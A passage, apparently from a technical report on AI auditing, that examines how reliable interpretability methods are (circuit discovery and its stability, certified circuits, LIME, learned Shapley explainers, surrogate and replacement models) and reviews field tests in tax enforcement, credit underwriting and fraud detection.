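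A second version of Guided-AP uses exact measurements from earlier prompts to correct its estimates on new ones. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated the average error for each measured head, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 79% on one model and 75% on the other, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. The measurements covered 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the measured effects as the averages, without the gradient estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

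On name resolution in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure made the averages 52% less accurate. The procedure used its 1,600 measurements on the largest estimates for each prompt, so it measured a head only on prompts where that head's estimate was high, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. On subject–verb agreement, the procedure produced no clear gain.

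Learning from earlier prompts also has a fixed cost. Zhang and colleagues project that, where it helped, it would pay for itself after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis with fewer prompts, the auditor would do better to spend the money on direct measurements.

### Circuits that change with the data

Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate effects for individual components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. To test a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it at once and see whether the behaviour remains. This can reveal a pair of backup heads that individual patching misses, if both are outside the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher express the result as a ratio in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). If switching from one prompt to the other changes the full model's output by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. When the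 full model's change is close to zero, the ratio can be far from 1 even if the circuit is only slightly wrong.

A circuit can pass this test and still depend heavily on the prompts that produced it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studied EAP-IG, which scores the connections between components using Integrated Gradients between two prompts. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was about half the mean, so some of the variation does not come from approximation. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

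To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new data sets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap over three models and three tasks was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means sharing about 72. The circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.80, and an average error of 15%, but this average leaves out subject–verb agreement, where circuit errors were very high in at least one model.

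Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the "greater-than" task. Their errors were almost the same, 20% and 19%, but their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared connections. An auditor who knew of only one circuit could easily overestimate what disabling it would achieve.

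Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled data sets. The circuits in their tests averaged well below 0.8.

Wu and colleagues traced part of the instability to EAP-IG giving every step between the two prompts the same weight when it averages gradients. A component's activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second, and the gradients are 1.0 and 0.1. Equal weights give a score of 0.55. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the actual change in activation, which gives 0.91. They prove that CEAP ranks components in the order of their exact patching effects whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that EAP-IG does not always do so. In models with up to 2.8 billion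 parameters, the overlap between circuits from different samples was at least about as high with CEAP, and often higher.

Even with better scores, the circuits still depended on how the prompts were worded. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups that shared almost no circuitry with each other, though circuits within each group had much in common. They conclude that finding one circuit for everything a model does on a task may be infeasible, since the task can take countless forms. A circuit found with one way of asking for attack code might therefore reveal little about how the model answers a differently worded request.

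### Circuits with proofs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces sampled tests of a circuit with proofs of two properties. Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's for every input in a small region around the chosen examples. Patching robustness means that the circuit's output on the chosen examples stays within $\delta$ when the rest of the network is set to any values that some input in the region could produce.

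To prove input robustness, the method connects a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then uses a verification program to check whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than $\delta$. The search starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the program can still prove the property.

These circuits were compared with ordinary ones, found by testing a sample of inputs or by patching with fixed values. The table shows how many of the ordinary circuits had the property and how long it took to find a circuit with a proof.

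| Images | Ordinary circuits with input robustness | Time with proof | Ordinary circuits with patching robustness | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 47% | 50 minutes | 33–46% | 90 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19% | 10 minutes | 56–58% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28% | 17 minutes | 38–41% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 10% | 3 minutes | 57–63% | 3 minutes |

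All the circuits with proofs had the property, and they were about the same size as the others. The ordinary searches took less than a second. But the networks were small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the chosen inputs, and rewording a prompt is usually a much larger change.

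In the same work, Hadad and colleagues show why removing components one at a time can leave useless ones in a circuit. Suppose two components each flip a yes/no answer. Removing either one makes the answer wrong, so both look essential, but removing both leaves it right. They prove that this cannot happen if the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from that region is itself possible. The search then ends with a circuit that would lose the guarantee if any group of components were removed. They also search for small groups of components that break the behaviour when altered together, which would expose backup pairs, but they stop at groups of three because the number of combinations grows quickly.

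Proofs about stability are possible for larger models. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing search method on 1,000 random subsamples of a data set. In their default settings for images, each subsample omits each example with probability 0.6. They certify a component as part of the circuit if the 1,000 results show, with 99.9% confidence, that the search includes it more than 95% of the time. They certify it as outside the circuit if the search excludes it more than 95% of the time. They leave the remaining components out of the circuit without certifying them either way.

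The guarantee concerns edits to the data set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose someone adds an example. It is absent from 60% of subsamples, and the results for those do not change. A component's inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. With an inclusion threshold $\tau$ and an omission probability $p_{\text{del}}$, the number of edits the guarantee covers is

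$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

The default settings give $r=1$, so the guarantee covers an edit to a single example. Covering five edits at the same threshold requires omitting about 89% of the examples from each subsample. Anani and colleagues reach 59 edits with larger data sets, which requires omitting about 99%.

According to their theorem, the certified decision itself stays the same, but the formula supports only the weaker claim that the majority does. Suppose the search includes a component unless one particular example is present, and adding that example lowers the inclusion rate from 100% to 60%. The majority still favors inclusion, but a new certification would abstain.

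Because intermediate results are stored, the 1,000 searches take only about 2.4 times as long as one. The largest language model tested was GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. On three language tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the uncertified ones and still gave the right answer every time.

The results for images are harder to interpret. On photographs that image models often get wrong, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. But each circuit was tested only on images of the class it was built to recognise, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. A circuit that correctly classifies images the model gets wrong is also a poor explanation of the model's mistakes.

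A certified circuit can leave out components that an auditor needs to find. If a component matters for only two examples in the data set, 64% of subsamples contain at least one of them, so the procedure would typically abstain and drop the component. An auditor should therefore inspect the abstentions as well as the circuit. Systematic errors in the underlying search are worse because they do not lead to an abstention. If gradient estimates are too low for a component on nearly every prompt, nearly every subsample excludes it, and the procedure certifies with 99.9% confidence that it is not part of the circuit.

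## When a simpler model stands in for the audited one

A circuit keeps some of the audited model's own parts and drops the rest, whereas a surrogate is a separate model. An auditor's findings from a surrogate hold for the audited model only where the two behave alike. Researchers usually measure this agreement as an average over ordinary inputs, and the average can be high even if the surrogate behaves differently from the audited model on the inputs that matter most to an audit.

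### LIME's neighbourhood

When LIME fits its linear model, it gives less weight to altered copies that are farther from the original input. The analyst chooses the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants whose debt is between 30% and 45% of income, and 0 for everyone else. One applicant's debt is 35% of income. The fits in this table give equal weight to every debt level within a certain distance of 35% and exclude all others, to keep the arithmetic simple.

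| Debt levels included | Predicted change in output for 10 more points of debt |
|---|---|
| 31% to 39% | 0.00 |
| 25% to 45% | +0.56 |
| 15% to 55% | +0.07 |

Each line is the best possible fit to its range, with no sampling error. Depending on the width of the range, an auditor would conclude that debt has no effect, a large effect or a very small one. The auditor could not tell from any of the lines that slightly more than 10 extra points would change the output to 0.

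*Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives a similar example, in which one class lies in a band between two regions of the other and only one feature matters. LIME's score for that feature was stable far from the edges of the band, but near them it differed significantly between kernel widths of 1 and 2. In lending, applicants near an edge could easily have received the opposite decision, so they are likely to be the ones who complain.

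No settled rule exists for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that a strongly non-linear model needs a narrow neighbourhood, but how non-linear the model is varies from input to input, and the analyst usually doesn't know it. Some methods tune the width by running LIME many times, which cancels much of the computational saving.

The stability of an explanation also depends on the number of altered copies. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same case from a breast cancer data set, and only three features appeared consistently in the explanations. LIME reports a limited number of features, so small random differences can change which moderately important ones it includes. More copies would help, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough, so S-LIME keeps adding them until a statistical test indicates that the selection is stable. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that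 LIME spends most of its running time querying the audited model, so using fewer copies saves time but makes the instability worse.

An auditor can measure this instability by repeating the explanation and counting how often each feature appears, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) does. But repeating it at one kernel width cannot show whether that width was a bad choice.

### Networks that predict attributions

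Sampling is particularly unstable on long texts, which have many words to score. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on a model that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. With 200 samples per review, the average correlation between the word rankings from two runs was 0.16, and the runs shared about one of their top five words. With 8,000 samples the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took two minutes.

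A learned explainer is a neural network that takes an input and predicts its attributions in one step. FastSHAP (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains such a network without using correct Shapley values as targets. Each training step draws an input and a random subset of its features, predicts the input's attributions, and adds up those for the subset. It then compares this total with the rise the subset produces in the output of the model being explained, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. This is Kernel SHAP's regression, solved for all inputs together instead of one at a time.

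On three tabular data sets, FastSHAP was as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input, or as the best sampling method with 200 to 500. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took between 7.5 and 18 hours. Training FastSHAP took 11.6 hours on one image collection and 2.4 hours on another. Including training, it would take less total time than Kernel SHAP after about 1,500 images from the first collection or 130 from the second. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a more recent learned explainer for images, takes 4.5 hours to train on four processors and saves time overall after about 1,000 to 19,000 explanations, depending on the method it replaces. Because of this training time, learned explainers suit an audit of thousands of decisions better than an investigation of one.

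Another method, *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), trains the explainer on noisy attribution estimates that take little compute. Random errors in these estimates tend to cancel out over many training examples, but a shared bias does not. For the same amount of computation, the method's error was similar to FastSHAP's.

#### Unusual inputs

Jethani and colleagues prove that FastSHAP would give exact Shapley values with enough data, a flexible enough network and perfect training. But the proof covers only inputs that the training distribution can produce. If nobody in the training data combines a very high income with a postcode from a poor district, FastSHAP could give such an applicant any attribution without contradicting the theorem.

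By default, FastSHAP also relies on a second surrogate, a network that predicts the audited model's average output given only the features present. Any error in that network carries over into the attributions. As with other conditional averages, a feature that the model never uses can also receive a nonzero score.

Yang and colleagues trained an explainer on restaurant reviews and tested it on both restaurant and film reviews. They could not compute exact values, so they used averages over 25 random orders as the reference. The explainer's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the reference on restaurant reviews not used in training, and about 0.50 on sentences from film reviews. The film review result was still slightly better than the 0.46 from Kernel SHAP with 100 samples, and the explainer was more than 90 times faster. They still advise against using explanations on unfamiliar data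 without checking them, and note that the explainer can miss rare but important words that additional sampling can find.

An explainer can have a low average error and still rank words poorly. In a second task, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the learned explainer had a mean squared error of 0.0096, lower than the 0.0125 of Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples. Yet its rankings had a correlation of only 0.42 with the reference, compared with 0.74 for Kernel SHAP. If most words have attributions near zero, an explainer can achieve a low average error by getting those right, even if it puts the few important words in the wrong order.

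Learned explainers return the same scores each time, so rerunning them reveals no instability. But when Yang and colleagues retrained theirs on the same data with different random seeds, the rankings from two versions had a correlation of about 0.76. Training can also fail more visibly, as when their adaptation of FastSHAP to text reached a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.23 with the reference. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the training of such an adaptation as unstable and reports that it took three days on one processor.

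#### Flagging the bad explanations

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example of a learned explainer failing on a single input. A model classified a pizza review as negative. The learned explainer wrongly picked out "Better than" and missed "not amazing", the phrase picked out by a reference method requiring more computation.

They propose detecting such cases either by training 20 explainers with different random seeds and flagging the inputs on which the explainers disagree, or by training another network to predict the explainer's error. The table gives the mean squared error on all inputs and on the half that looked most reliable. The last column is calculated from the other two.

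| Data | All inputs | Most reliable half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the error was about eight times as large in the unreliable half. An auditor can use the sampling budget on that half. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a weighted average of the sampled and learned attributions was more accurate than either alone. In the pizza example, averaging reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.07.

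These warnings also depend on the training data. Twenty explainers trained without a certain kind of input may all make the same mistake on it, and a network trained to predict errors will have no examples of errors on such inputs. An auditor worried about a specific unusual group should sample its attributions directly.

### A small language model in place of a large one

LIME and Kernel SHAP can be expensive to run on commercial language models because the owner charges for every query. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate that explaining 50 outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 1,000 altered copies of each input, costs more than $100. Their method sends the altered copies to a small, cheap model and uses the resulting scores to explain the large one. They justify this by arguing that language models often respond alike to similar inputs.

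#### The screening test

Before relying on a small model for a task, the auditor tests it against the large one:

1. Choose an input on which both models give the same answer.
2. Explain it twice, once by querying the small model and once by querying the large one.
3. Measure the fidelity of each explanation, which is the share of altered copies on which its linear model correctly predicts the large model's answer.
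4. Calculate $d = q_{\text{small}} - 0.9\,q_{\text{large}}$, where $q$ is the fidelity. A positive $d$ means that the cheap explanation has at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive one.
5. After each new input, calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average of $d$. Accept the small model if the whole interval is above zero, and reject it if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise, test another input, up to a maximum of 50. If there is still no decision, reject the small model.

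Suppose the average of $d$ is 0.04 after 30 inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.077, so the small model passes.

The auditor then runs a simpler check on every input they want to explain, comparing the two models' answers. If the answers differ, the auditor discards the small model's explanation and queries the large model instead.

#### Fidelity and cost

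Liu and colleagues used 12 models, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on three main tasks: judging the sentiment of 2,210 sentences, answering 1,321 multiple-choice questions in five school subjects, and giving short answers to 200 factual questions. On average, 98.9% of the small models that passed the screen had the required fidelity over the whole data set. The few that passed wrongly averaged more than 89% of the large model's fidelity, just short of the 90% target. With LIME, the screen rejected 20% to 24% of the small models that were good enough, but these wrong rejections only add to the auditor's expenses.

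The reported 90.5% saving for GPT-4o matches the detailed results only if running the small models locally costs nothing. At the listed commercial prices, the best small model for each task saves about 87% on average. Savings were lowest for the school subjects, where the models disagreed more often and more inputs needed the expensive method.

The small model's explanations also helped in a practical test. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. On a sentiment task, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the small model's explanations, 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, and 87.1% with random removal.

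#### What passing the screen guarantees

The screen supports a claim about average fidelity on inputs where the two models agree. Suppose GPT-4o's own explanations have a fidelity of 0.90 on every input, while the small model's explanations have a fidelity of 0.90 on 98% of inputs and 0.30 on the rest. The small model's average is 0.888, well above the required 0.81, so it would probably pass even though its explanations are useless on one input in 50.

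The check on individual inputs compares only the answers. If both models recommend refusing a loan, one because of debt and the other because of postcode, the input passes the check and the auditor gets the wrong reason. A linear model can also have high fidelity without identifying any important word. If GPT-4o keeps its answer on 85% of the altered copies, a linear model that always predicts that answer has a fidelity of 85%.

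The 90% threshold is relative to the large model's own fidelity, so it is lower where the large model is hard to explain. On chemistry questions, GPT-4o's own LIME explanations had a fidelity of 80.4%. Those from Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, had 58.6% over all questions and 73.4% on questions where the two models agreed. Although 73.4% is 91% of GPT-4o's own fidelity, just above the threshold, explanations at that level still mispredict more than a quarter of the altered copies.

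The stated confidence is also too high for borderline cases. Checking the interval after every new input gives an unsuitable model many chances to pass. A model exactly at the threshold has roughly a 15% chance of passing within 50 checks at this level, compared with 2.5% for a single check. The observed precision was much better, presumably because few of the models tested were so close to the threshold. Fixing the number of inputs in advance would avoid the problem.

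For a frontier audit, a bigger obstacle is that a small model may lack the ability under investigation. If it can't write working attack code, its answers will differ from the large model's on the prompts the auditor wants to explain. The check on individual inputs then sends those prompts to the large model, which is safe but saves no money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between models may weaken on tasks that require complex reasoning. The cost of queries is also small next to an audit budget of several hundred thousand dollars. Even this large study spent only about $20,000 on queries to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.

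### Replacement models and error terms

Researchers with access to a model's internals can replace some of its parts with more readable ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced the blocks of neurons in an 18-layer language model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a large set of "features" to reproduce the outputs of these blocks. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable concept. It reads the model's internal state at one layer and contributes to the reproduced outputs for that layer and all later ones. Training penalises differences from the original outputs, and it also penalises feature activity so that few features are active at once.

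The largest replacement model built for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Matching the original is difficult partly because small errors in one layer feed into later ones and build up.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model with error terms. Each error term is the difference between what a block produced on that prompt and what the features produced. They also fix the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly.

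This exact match is no evidence that the features are accurate. If a block's true output in some direction is 10 and the features produce 7, the error term is 3. If the features produce only 1, the error term is 9, and the total is still 10. Error terms also have no inputs in the graph that researchers draw to trace the computation, so the graph can show that an error term pushed the model towards an answer, but not what caused the error term. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of the traced behaviour passes through error terms.

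A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which typically reduces the behaviour explained by a further 20%.

Fixing the attention patterns can create a false negative. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph showed clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" had almost no influence. They suggest that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain. Someone reading the graph alone might conclude that the word hardly matters.

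Two models can produce the same output by different mechanisms, so a better test is to change a feature's activity in the original model and see whether the effects match those in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that they generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations. Outsiders can now attempt similar tests on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for such tools, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides a software library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

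### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Testing a surrogate on familiar inputs can mislead us about how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as "([])". The models had to choose the right closing bracket from 20 types. They then simplified the models' attention mechanism by keeping only the few directions along which its internal vectors varied most.

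With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. An auditor who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do, which is dangerous if the ability is harmful.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues restricted the attention mechanism to the highest-scoring position, instead of letting it spread attention over several. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on more deeply nested brackets, so an auditor relying on it would have missed some of the original's failures.

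A similar problem appeared in models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% in Java, and to as little as 61% in languages the model had not seen. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The models were small and the effect varied by task, so these figures don't predict the size of the gap in a frontier model.

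One likely cause is that a simplification keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation in the data used to build it. A model may represent a rare feature only weakly, and the simplification then drops it with little loss of average accuracy. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar data when building the simplification might help, but the auditor has to know which data to include.

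### A dangerous behaviour on one input in 2,000

Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in 2,000, and its surrogate agrees with it on 99.9% of inputs. In 100,000 inputs there are 50 dangerous cases and 100 disagreements, so the surrogate could miss every dangerous case:

| | Surrogate harmless | Surrogate dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Audited model harmless** | 99,900 | 50 |
| **Audited model dangerous** | 50 | 0 |

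This surrogate behaves dangerously as often as the audited model does, but always on different inputs. A surrogate that never behaved dangerously would agree with the audited model more often, on 99.95% of inputs, so any training method that rewards only average agreement would select that one instead.

A modest test set may contain no dangerous inputs. With 1,000 random inputs, the chance of this is 61%, and the auditor needs about 6,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous input.

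An auditor who measures only overall agreement needs it to be at least 99.995% to be sure that the surrogate reproduces at least 90% of the dangerous cases. Showing agreement that high with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 random inputs with no disagreements.

Testing the surrogate separately on dangerous inputs is more direct. If it reproduces the audited model's behaviour on all of 29 randomly chosen dangerous cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it does so on at least 90% of such cases. Finding 29 cases by random search would take about 58,000 runs of the audited model, so using the surrogate saves little computation unless earlier testing has shown where to look. Cases from a targeted search may also be unrepresentative, and the 90% figure would then apply only to the kind of cases that search finds.

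## Field tests where the right answer was known

Most of the tests described so far compare one calculation with another, such as a sampled Shapley value with an exact one. A field test compares an explanation with something outside the model, such as the amount a tax inspector found missing from one line of a return. Three studies have done this, in tax enforcement, consumer lending and fraud detection. Their models were far simpler than frontier models, but the tasks resembled work that people do for a living.

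### Misreported lines on tax returns

A Stanford University team working with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tested whether explanations could show inspectors which lines of a suspicious tax return to check.

The test used line-by-line audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which included returns that nobody suspected. Ordinary audits would have made a poor test because they are rare and the IRS chooses whom to audit. *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, reports about 780,000 audits for tax year 2014, out of more than 148 million returns.

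The team split one component of taxpayers' total under-reporting into the amounts misreported on each line that feeds into it. They could then check whether explanations of the combined risk recovered the risk on each line.

Better models produced better explanations, but even with a theoretically perfect model, the explanations did not accurately capture the true risk on each line. Predicting that risk directly could be more accurate, while simple rules of thumb often missed its complexity.

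A made-up example shows how explanations of a perfect model can fail. Suppose taxpayers with low income and high expenses always overstate their expenses by $6,000, and everyone else is honest. The model predicts the total under-reporting without error. The reference taxpayer has high income and low expenses.

| Lines with the taxpayer's own values | Predicted under-reporting |
|---|---|
| none | $0 |
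| income | $0 |
| expenses | $0 |
| income and expenses | $6,000 |

The exact Shapley value is $3,000 for each line, although the entire false amount is on the expenses line. The scores correctly show that both lines affected the prediction. But the inspector wanted to know which line was false, and the scores assign half of the total to the accurate one.

The choice of reference taxpayer can also hide an error completely, just as comparing applicants from the same postcode hid the effect of postcode. If everyone, including the reference taxpayer, overstates travel costs by $2,000, every line scores zero.

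Training a separate model for each line avoids both problems, because each model predicts the amount the inspector is looking for. In the first example, the models would give $6,000 for expenses and $0 for income. However, training them requires records of what was wrong on each line, while a model of the total needs only the totals. Where such records exist, an auditor should consider predicting these amounts directly before trying to infer them from an explanation.

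The audits are an imperfect record of the truth. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues found in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* that random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on the owners' returns. If an explanation correctly pointed to income the inspectors missed, the test would count it as wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the component under study includes such income.

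### Diagnostic tools for credit models

Nobody can inspect a credit model and find a definitive list of the reasons for a refusal. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, says that its evaluation had no "ground truth" explanations. The researchers instead measured what happened when someone used the explanations.

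The full study, by Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, covered tools from seven companies: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much the model's accuracy falls.

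Each company applied its tools to the same four credit models. The simplest was a logistic regression with just over forty features, and the most complex was a neural network with several hundred. Four companies also contributed their own models. The data came from a credit bureau and covered a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

#### Fidelity and consistency

In this study, fidelity is a tool's ability to identify features that relate to a model's predictions. Consistency is the degree to which different tools identify the same features. Usability is whether the information helps someone complete a task, such as telling a refused applicant how to improve their chances.

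Perturbation is one way to test fidelity without knowing the true explanation. The tester changes the features that a tool names and measures how far the prediction moves. In the three-feature credit example, replacing debt with its baseline value lowers the applicant's predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.30, and replacing income instead lowers it to 0.40.

If one tool ranks debt as the main reason and another ranks income first, both have found a feature that makes a large difference, and an applicant could benefit from either answer. Disagreement between tools is therefore weak evidence that one of them is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, since two tools can share the same unsuitable baseline.

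Blattner and colleagues examined three regulatory areas: reasons for refusal, disparate impact and model risk management. In each area, some tools gave relevant information about how the models behaved, but no tool did best in every area or on every task. The researchers did not aim to name the best or worst product, and they recommend choosing a tool for the particular model and task. A good result on refusal letters would therefore not show that a tool is suitable for checking discrimination.

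#### Using explanations to make a model fairer

The fair-lending test is the clearest example of explanations failing in use. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same project, describes it in detail. The companies first listed the ten features that contributed most to the gap between groups in each model. They were then invited to recommend a less discriminatory version of the model, and four did. The research team added a method of its own.

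The researchers measured accuracy and fairness separately. One fairness measure was the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate for a minority group divided by the rate for other applicants. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. If a lender approves 40% of minority applicants and 50% of others, the ratio is 0.80.

Two responses recommended dropping the features most closely related to the disparity, but they disagreed about how many features to drop and which ones. Dropping the features made the models significantly less accurate without making them significantly fairer.

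Three methods that automated more of the search did much better:

- The research team's method trained the model to maximise accuracy and minimise disparity at the same time. Varying the weight on each goal produced a range of models to choose from.
- Another method combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, which uses a separate model to detect disparities during training and feeds the result back.
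- A third tried many combinations of features and training settings without using anyone's protected characteristics. A compliance team could then compare the resulting models for fairness and accuracy.

These methods differed in approach and produced different models, but all were useful. They also worked on a new data set with a different mix of applicants. No method was best in every case, because the ranking depended on the type of credit model and the measure of fairness.

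FinRegLab suggests that the automated methods did better because they took more features into account. A disparity can be spread thinly over hundreds of inputs, so removing the few largest contributors may leave most of it. Those inputs may also be among the best predictors of default, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

Even an accurate list of contributors describes only the existing model. Once a lender drops a feature and retrains, the new model can give more weight to the remaining features. Knowing what contributes to a disparity is therefore not enough to remove it, and the failure does not show that the tools had identified the wrong features.

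#### What has changed since 2023

The study's data and products are several years old, so its results are a poor guide to what any of the seven companies sells today. The credit bureau also required the researchers to mask some feature names, which made it harder for the companies to judge whether a feature had a sensible connection to creditworthiness. Most of the lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues in 2026 start with that judgment.

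The design also cannot show how much of the disagreement came from approximation, because each company made its own choices about baselines, sampling and computation. Later work has continued to find problems that do not come from sampling. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), published on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, argues that an assumption underlying popular attribution methods distorts their explanations.

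### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. Only five were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

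The cases came from five data sets: card payments, two sets of credit records, incomes and health risks in pregnancy. For each case, a participant saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look at the case's data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

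The study compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in what they substitute for absent features. Participants did not know which version they were seeing, and some reviews had no explanation. A learned explainer of the same general type as FastSHAP produced the scores for every version.

The table shows how often the learned explainer's top feature matched the top feature from a reference calculation, Kernel SHAP with many samples. The other columns give odds ratios relative to no explanation, where 1 means no difference.

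| Values used for absent features | Top feature matched | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 90% | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| the average | 83% | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| random values within a range | 86% | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| those of a random real case | 80% | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| each from a different real case | 82% | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| those of similar cases | 63% | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| those of an altered case with a target outcome | 53% | 1.02 | 1.55 |
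| those of cases with scores in a chosen range | 90% | 0.79 | 1.30 |

#### Accuracy and confidence

None of the eight accuracy results was statistically significant, so the study demonstrated no gain, but it was too small to rule out moderate effects. For the version based on similar cases, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range is consistent with anything from 73% to 85% with one.

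The increase in confidence was clearer. If half of all reviews would be "strong" without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share to 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that explanations consistently increased confidence, and all eight estimated odds ratios are above 1. But the effect was strong for only three versions and barely significant for a fourth, and the estimates for the other four are compatible with no effect.

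The explanations did not save time on typical cases either. The median review took about 16% longer with the zero baseline and 11% longer with random values within a range.

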